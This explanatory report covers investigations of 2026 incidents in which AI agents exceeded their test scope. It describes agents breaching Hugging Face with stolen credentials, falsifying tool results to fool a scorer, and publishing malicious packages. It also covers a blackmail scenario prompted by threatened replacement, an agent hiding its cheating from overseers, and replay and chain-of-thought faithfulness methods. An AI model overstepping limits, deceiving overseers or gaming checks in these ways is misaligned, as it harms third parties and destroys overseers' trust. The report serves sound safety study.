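The investigators could not classify messages by project from the text alone, because agents wrote in a dense shorthand. A typical request for help reads "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". So they had Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read and summarise what those messages meant in context. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. Terra could not reliably tell attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records, so the investigators merged the two categories.

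### What the larger dataset changed

"PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was the name of an agent, usually the successor to the one that had started the board. The investigators learned this on their third visit, having taken it on the first two for a stage in one of the agents' projects. The agent was one of the main organisers. It had inherited its predecessor's notes and a large budget, and it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received orders that originated with it.

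The early data also left it unclear whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and after the second visit the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could trace messages under one name to one run, and they became more confident that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. They could then follow projects that agents had handed to one another over several days. In one, agents that were nearly out of budget collected information about the scorer for the others, giving up their own chances of passing.

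Some findings still rest on the earlier, smaller dataset. METR reports that agents often recognised that what they were doing was not intended, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The classifiers behind this finding covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough for good evidence that some agents knew, but not enough to estimate what share did.

### Mistakes by the analysis agents

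METR acknowledges that some of the automated analysis was poor. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent, comparing two sets of transcripts, reported differences that did not exist. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and it expects that others remain undiscovered. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

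Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

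This makes METR's favorable findings about the agents less certain than its unfavorable ones. For example, the sweeps found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks, but a model inclined to excuse such reasoning would produce the same result even if it were common. On some questions the bias could be in the opposite direction, since METR suspects Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

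Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had. Repeating a few of the sweeps with another developer's model would have been a useful check, because that model would be less likely to share Sol's biases. METR needed automation whichever model it used, and says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without it.

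The published accounts still differ on small facts. METR and OpenAI quote the same excited line of reasoning from the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials, but METR says the agent had found two working credentials and OpenAI says it had found 14. OpenAI commented on several drafts of METR's report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and so could not compare the numbers. They may count different things, such as the first credentials that worked and all those the agent eventually recovered.

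### Falsified tool results

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that the agent had falsified. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and often said so in their reasoning. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified results. The investigators discovered them during follow-up work on the third visit, then ran a separate sweep to count them. That sweep also missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably higher.

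All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. METR argues that if agents had moved on to extensive, well-hidden falsification, it should also have found some moderately severe cases. The argument is reasonable, but its evidence comes from the same transcripts. The message board could provide a partial check, since agents usually announced their successes there. METR saw no announcement of anything more ambitious, though it did not search thoroughly.

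OpenAI's report reads differently. The two statements are:

- METR: agents falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale.
- OpenAI: none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the tool record affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Both can be true if graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts. But METR guesses that a scorer that read transcripts would have used ones like those METR received, which contained false results. Neither report explains the difference, so for now OpenAI's statement is weak evidence that investigators can trust the tool results in a transcript.

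The falsified results do little to undermine the main account, because they were brief and occurred in a small minority of runs. Many of the events also left traces on the message board or in Hugging Face's systems.

### The terms of access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the parts whose meaning they weren't sure of. Readers have to trust these paraphrases because they can't interpret the original wording themselves. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model and how often containers reset.

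As a safeguard, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. They took no payment apart from the free model time. They acknowledge knowing, while negotiating the text, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but say they stand by their conclusions.

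The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, whether there had been similar incidents, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

The exact instructions are also missing. METR reports that agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt and that the company did not answer a question about it. Companies can alter ExploitGym's standard prompts, so outsiders can't check how clearly OpenAI stated the limits.

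### How the two companies found the connection

A few matching identifiers were enough for OpenAI and Hugging Face to discover that they were dealing with the same attack, but the investigators needed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of model time to explain what the agents had been doing.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had already recognised that an autonomous AI system carried out the entire intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had by then missed the significance of earlier warnings from its own security systems. On 19 July another alert flagged unusual activity around the credentials of OpenAI's package server, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face.

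While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found an account on another company's storage service where agents had been leaving files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its systems. OpenAI says Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI made the connection public the next day in a notice (OpenAI, 2026), which it later updated to announce the outside assessment.

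The matching credentials suggested a common incident but did not prove it, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them. OpenAI says only that the match made a common incident possible. The hostname was much more specific, since it belonged to a server OpenAI ran for its own research. The shared storage account was a third link between the two investigations. Two organisations had recorded these details separately, and comparing them did not require interpreting an agent's reasoning.

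Hugging Face also reconstructed much of the attack without OpenAI's transcripts. Its timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's staff recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", but METR's transcripts show hundreds of separate runs. Agents that shared the same tools and credentials could easily look like a single attacker to the victim.

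### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face and the investigators also came to different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent had expected to find ExploitGym's reference solutions on its platform, and believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). This was a sensible inference from the agents' actions, because they did download private benchmark data. But an agent might download the same file either to get the answers or to learn how a scorer works.

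METR concluded that information about the scorer was the more important motive. Its analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July and tagged every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
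| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent had to choose one main reason for each agent, and it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are weak support on their own. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, and the top two categories overlap because an agent might look for the record of another run to learn how the scorer had judged it.

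The order of events is better evidence. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a method for producing the flag for any task, and one of them confirmed it against a real flag. They attacked Hugging Face more than a day later. The investigators told Forlini that by then most of the agents had little need to steal answers. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but it also says many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

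It is harder to establish why agents went to such lengths. Both reports attribute it to impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. However, some of the unsolved tasks may be difficult rather than impossible.

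The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, yet OpenAI's models had at some point produced a correct answer for 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of the earlier correct answers were also obtained another way, which OpenAI's grader would not have detected.

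The obvious test would be to rerun the same model on the same tasks, either without the impossible ones or with an acceptable way to give up, and see whether the agents still looked for a way out. The investigators could not do this because the main model had been deactivated, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

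## Replaying and editing transcripts to test an explanation

METR could not rerun the main model from the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic and AISI still had the models from their own incidents. In September and October 2026, they published three studies in which they restarted agents partway through old transcripts, often after editing the text, to test explanations of what the agents had done.

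### One run out of many

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can end differently. A transcript records only one run. If an agent attacked a server in the only run on record, the probability of an attack from the same starting point could be anything above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

An explanation of an agent's action also implies something about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If it attacked a server because it thought the server was part of an exercise, it would have been less likely to attack had it thought otherwise. The transcript doesn't include a run where it thought otherwise, but investigators with access to the model can produce one. Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, usually many times, to see how often it does the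 same thing. In an edited replay, investigators first change something in the text before that point, such as a tool's output, and then compare the rates with and without the change.

In an invented case, an agent in a hacking exercise attacks an outside company's server after writing that the server belongs to the exercise. Investigators restart the agent 20 times from the step before the attack, and it attacks in 16 of them. The estimated rate p is 0.8. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval, with n = 20 and z = 1.96, is

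(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192,

or about 58% to 92%. The attack was probably no fluke, but the replays don't yet show why it happened.

The investigators then add the company's registration record to the last tool output and run 20 more replays. The agent attacks in nine of them, or 45%. The drop is 35 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 58 points, so the record probably made a difference, but the effect could be small or very large. With 200 replays of each kind and the same rates, the interval would be about 26 to 43 points. The investigators should also try adding an irrelevant record of the same length, in case any added text makes the agent less likely to attack. They should read the transcripts of the nine attacks to see whether the agent noticed who owned the server.

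The intervals cover only random variation between samples from one starting point, not how results would differ on other tasks or at other moments in the same run.

### Five ways to question a run

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) combined both kinds of replay with three other methods.

| Method | What investigators do | What it can show | Main weakness |
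| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | Rerun the model from a chosen step | How likely the action was from there | Gives no reason for the action |
| Edited replay | Change the earlier text, rerun and compare | Whether that text affected the action | The edit may look artificial |
| Follow-up questions | Stop the run and ask the model about it | How it describes its situation at that point | The answer may be invented, and depends on the wording |
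| Evidence without context | Show each tool output alone to a fresh copy of the model | Whether the model can recognise what the output means | Takes away relevant information along with any bias |
| Reading activations | Use other tools to turn the network's internal numbers into words | Hints of something the model did not write | The tools can produce false descriptions |

Anthropic puts the most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic had just retracted a claim that rested on written reasoning. Replays don't require the model to know its reasons or report them honestly, but someone or something still has to grade the results. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It is most confident in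 comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts both sides.

### Which sentence mattered

Researchers can resample at a much finer scale, one sentence of reasoning at a time. Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy developed a method for this in *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper about models solving mathematics problems. They ran the model 100 times from just before a given sentence, had it write a new one, and kept the runs where the new sentence meant something different. They then compared the final answers in those runs with those from runs that kept the original sentence, and treated the sentence as important if the answers changed a lot.

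A few sentences mattered far more than the rest, and these usually set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five hexadecimal digits stands for four bits and the first of those 20 bits is a zero, which doesn't count. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead, which led it toward the right answer.

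*Thought Branches*, a follow-up by Macar, Bogdan, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, applied the method to decisions. In one test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail an executive. Its reasoning sometimes mentions self-preservation. Resampling those sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although a reader of the transcript would naturally take self-preservation as the motive.

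In the follow-up, models often wrote a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped coming back. Plans were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects. Sentences the researchers wrote themselves had smaller and less stable effects on decisions than sentences the model had produced. This suggests that an edited replay can fail to change an agent's behaviour because the edit was unnatural, even when the idea behind it matters.

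Sentence-level resampling takes a lot of compute. A solution of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations, and a long agent run can include thousands of actions, each with its own reasoning. In its September assessment, which lists Bogdan as first author, Anthropic therefore resampled from only a few decisive moments.

### Anthropic withdraws a claim about belief

When Anthropic reported the first three break-ins in July, it called them closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked because it believed the targets were part of the simulation. This explanation was plausible because the instructions said Claude had no internet access, which a configuration error had made untrue, and the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning.

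By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming motivated reasoning as well as poor security. On 9 September it withdrew the July claim, saying it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Of the incidents, Mythos 5's upload to PyPI worried Anthropic most. The agent had read that a user in the exercise regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It decided to publish malicious code under that name and spent most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions trying to open an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all security companies' scanners. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

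Anthropic showed each tool output from this run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. In the run itself, the agent clearly read an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the fresh copies had to answer a question about realism, while the agent ignored the subject in 27% of cases because it was busy with something else. The agent had also read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Still, it described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and never systematically tested whether they were.

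When asked follow-up questions, the agent acknowledged a possible effect on real systems less often as the run went on. It did so up to 88% of the time soon after it settled on the PyPI plan, well before the evidence had accumulated. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package.

The edited replays test the July explanation most directly. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Just before the agent committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the service was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the agent still took the next step outside the exercise about 45% of the time. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete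 simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Anthropic also tried stronger evidence, inserting a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service. Mythos 5 then never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This counts against the idea that the agent didn't care whether anyone got hurt. The two edits together suggest that it would stop only when nearly certain that the target was real. But a real server would be unlikely to display a statement that it was not emulated, so the agent may have taken the line as a message from the people running the exercise.

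Reminders quickly became less effective the further they were from a harmful action. Anthropic inserted a user message at different points before the action, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before the action, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the agent's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow.

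Anthropic's two tools for reading activations added a little evidence. One, a natural language autoencoder, writes a paragraph describing what activations represent. The agent's reasoning called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these, the tool's descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can contain fabricated details.

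### A halt that looked like luck

An unreleased Anthropic research model caused another of the incidents. After its target machine shut down automatically, the model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, concluded that it was looking at a replica of the whole internet, and attacked neighbouring machines. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

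In the transcript, the model made a mistake, discovered it and withdrew, which is fairly reassuring on its own. Anthropic then restarted the model from the moment it recognized the mistake and let it run for up to ten actions. It withdrew in only 5.5% of these replays.

The original halt was a biased sample in one respect. Investigators chose that moment because the model had stopped there, while an agent in a long run has many chances to stop and needs to take only one. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping at some point within 120 actions would be

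1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%.

The attack could go on indefinitely if the chances are closely linked, so that a model that continues once will nearly always continue again. Anthropic doesn't know how closely the chances are linked.

Editing the context to make the company look fictitious reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Anthropic also tried prefills, writing the opening of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. The model always backed off when the opening said the situation was real, and never when it called the situation a simulation. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so such experiments need a control.

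Two further replays suggest that the impossible task was part of the cause. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of the target going down. When Anthropic showed the model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it left the real machines alone but always searched for simulated ones. A model that keeps searching for a permitted target when none exists is likely to eventually mistake a real machine for one.

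### Permission mattered more than realism

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name, whose site it could reach from the exercise. Its reasoning mentioned real users, and it then downloaded and altered their records. It never mistook its target for a simulation, so the July explanation did not fit this incident. Anthropic instead tested whether the agent had acted because it thought it had permission. It added one cue at a time and counted the replays in which the agent acted on the company's site.

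| Text added to the transcript | Any action on the site | Writing, scanning or trying to bypass the login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the site saying access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest of Anthropic's results, because proof that the company was real had almost no effect, while a notice about permission had a large one. It doesn't rule out recklessness, though, since Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays of the key moments.

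### Putting other models in the same place

Investigators can also have a different model take the next step in a transcript. Anthropic gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, transcripts cut off just before each harmful action. They usually chose a milder action than the original agent had, but Opus 5 nearly always carried on when given the research model's transcript. However, the newer models were continuing another model's work, and each took only one turn.

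Anthropic therefore also built new exercises from scratch, with a simulated internet and no solution within the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run where Mythos 5 took such an action, it treated something as fake in its reasoning. This was usually the whole environment, but in 24% of these runs it accepted that the systems were real and decided that the people were bots or actors.

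Another exercise was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It is about as close as anyone has come to the rerun METR could not do. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, though it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's model.

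### Two studies of the AISI incident

In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 had real internet access, as intended. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's GitHub project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had noted in August that misconfigured instructions in some runs led the agent to think it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. The misconfiguration could not be the whole cause, because the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

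Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affected its actions. When the agent was about to submit the malicious code, they had it summarise the run, as it does during compaction. They then edited the summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another language model simulating the tools' outputs. They ran 25 replays for each number of edits. In a separate branch, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

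With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate of continuing is probably above 86%. The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in three of 25 replays (12%). Those three are worrying, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, and the investigators counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

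Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone. The question prompts a model to think about harm, but only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about it. The gap between answers and actions may therefore reflect a failure to consider harm more than a decision to attack despite it. The result also depends on the question's wording. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

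Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on the subject, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the fact that the year was 2026. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues count as a sign of motivated reasoning. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and bad arguments for that true conclusion would have been harder to spot. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, which lack of ability can't explain.

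Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It covers the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which the agent went beyond the test's limits. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the main transcript, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that editing the agent's notes before the attack began, to warn of harm to real people, reduced Mythos 5's rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

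Anthropic's warning prevented most attacks, but AISI saw no attacks prevented by its 16 edits. The most likely reason for the difference is that AISI made its edits late, when the malicious code was ready to submit. Anthropic's momentum explanation fits both results and the fading reminders in the PyPI case. Infobae reports that, in Anthropic's account, the agent came to believe from its own progress notes that its route was already approved. Compaction could make this worse, because a guess in an early step can reappear in the summary as an established fact.

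### Better training or better test-taking

AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, in which each model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. Mythos 5 did worst of the four models that both AISI and Anthropic tested, in both sets of results, but the numbers otherwise differ widely.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempt to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
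| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action than AISI did, and the model running its scenarios tried to provoke misbehaviour. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since most of that model's runs hit a length limit. Both columns show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but neither predicts how often these agents would attack someone in ordinary use.

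AISI says it can't tell whether the reason was training or awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates AISI's position by describing it and Anthropic as disagreeing about which it was.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence for training as a cause. Its "alignment environments" include deliberately impossible tasks that reward an agent only if it accepts failure. Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later replayed part of that training with an edit, in effect, by returning to a checkpoint from midway through and training a second version with more of these environments. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the average was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos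 5 and 2.8 for the second version. Anthropic now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

AISI's doubt comes from what the models wrote. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether it would behave) in 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may hold back only because of it, whereas the belief that a target is simulated tends to come before harmful actions. An agent can suspect a test and believe the target is simulated at the same time, so a replay that changes one belief may also change the other.

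Editing the models' reasoning can help distinguish the two explanations. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research did this with models that sometimes lied or secretly broke rules. Removing a model's suspicion that it was being tested made this behaviour more common, and adding the suspicion made it rarer. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still refused to attack after the suspicion was removed from their reasoning, that would be good evidence that training explains the refusals.

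For now, it is reasonable to think that training explains part of the improvement, because Anthropic's second version started from the same checkpoint as Mythos 5 and differed mainly in the training that followed. But Anthropic scored the second version in simulated scenarios too, and practice on impossible tasks might teach a model to recognise these scenarios as well as to behave better in them.

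### Objections to replays

Critics can say that a replay is itself a simulation, so an agent that calls its target fake is right. This objection is serious for long replays, where a language model has to invent every reply. In 89% of AISI's 100-scenario runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% or fewer for other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. The objection is much weaker for single-turn replays, because the agent sees the real record of the incident, apart from any edit, and investigators grade its next action before anything has to be invented.

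Järviniemi and colleagues add that an agent's claim to be in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one. They cite OpenAI's finding that models expressed this suspicion in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Evaluators who dismiss bad behaviour whenever the agent calls its surroundings fake would have dismissed the PyPI attack.

Edits can also look planted. In AISI's replays, the summary with the "DO NOT ATTACK" section contradicted itself, and Mythos 5 commented on the contradiction in its reasoning. An agent that distrusts an edit may ignore it, which would make the true cause look unimportant. Investigators can reduce this problem by testing several wordings and adding neutral edits for comparison. They can also resample until the model writes the desired sentence itself, as in *Thought Branches*. The Opus 4.7 result is less vulnerable to this problem, because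 a real site might show either the registration record or the banner, and only the banner had much effect.

Answers to follow-up questions are the easiest evidence to challenge, since a model may make up a reason when asked for one. Anthropic's own results show that these answers are unstable. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every case that it had none, though the question strongly hinted at that answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when told that no operator would read them. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it took back the admission in 56% of cases.

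Such answers can't establish what an agent believed during the original run. They are more useful when investigators ask an identically worded question at different points and compare the answers, because invented answers have no obvious reason to change as the agent progresses. Mythos 5's admissions of harm fell from 88% to almost zero as it continued with its plan, and AISI found the same pattern when it repeated a question after every turn of its own replays.

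## Experiments on whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

When investigators can't replay a run, they rely mostly on the chain of thought to learn an agent's reasons. To test how far people can trust it, researchers have given models a known reason to choose a particular answer and then checked whether that reason appeared in the chain of thought.

### Omission, rationalisation and concealment

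Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what really produced an answer or action. Measuring this requires a test for causes, and researchers usually count something as a cause if removing it would have changed the answer or made it less likely. Reasoning is faithful about a cause if it describes the role that cause really had. No reasoning is faithful about everything, because a model does billions of calculations to produce a single word.

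Reasoning can fail this standard in three ways. Suppose the prompt for the invented coding agent that changed a test's expected date said that passing tests would earn a reward, and that without this line the agent would have left the date alone. If the agent writes about calendar rules and never mentions the reward, it has omitted a cause. If the network had already selected the edit before the agent wrote its argument that the test was wrong, the argument is a rationalisation, a reason made up afterwards. If the agent left out the reward so that a reader wouldn't object, it deliberately concealed the cause.

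Omission, rationalisation and concealment could all produce the same text. Researchers can establish an omission by replaying the run without the line about the reward. To show rationalisation, they need evidence that the decision came before the argument, and to show concealment, they need evidence of the omission's purpose.

An agent can also deceive a user while reasoning about it openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, describes an early version that accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this, so the reasoning was apparently faithful even though the submission was misleading.

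### The hint experiment

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In an invented example, researchers ask a model 1,000 questions. The model switches its answer on 240 of them after researchers add a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 96 of those 240. Measured faithfulness is 96/240, or 40%.

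Some of those switches would have happened anyway through random variation. Suppose the researchers repeat the questions without hints and 40 answers move to the same options. The hint then caused only about 200 of the 240 switches. If all 96 mentions belong to those 200, faithfulness is 48%. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports this kind of variation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 difficult science questions wrong, then answered 16 of them correctly when METR asked them again with no clue.

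The experiment also discards most of its data, because it leaves out cases where the model keeps its answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of them failed to mention the hint in these cases too. They may have considered the hint and rejected it, or it may have had no effect.

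### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's faithfulness was 60% when the hint was someone's opinion and 0% when it was grading code that revealed the answer. The paper adjusted for lucky guesses, but METR points out that the adjustment assumes the model is equally likely to guess any option, while a model that has ruled out two of four will guess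 right half the time. METR also found that small changes in how it presented a clue could change the measured faithfulness.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic still cites both papers as evidence that models leave important unflattering information out of their reasoning, and says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons.

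Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but the figures depend heavily on the grading method. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded the same kinds of hint with both a Claude Sonnet model as judge and a separate automated pipeline.

| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful, by the Sonnet judge | Faithful, by the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
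| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sycophancy hints produce the second-lowest faithfulness rate under one grading method and the highest under the other. A 40-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect different graders rather than different models. Faithfulness also varied between models. The Sonnet judge rated Step-3.5-Flash faithful only 13.9% of the time on consistency hints, for example.

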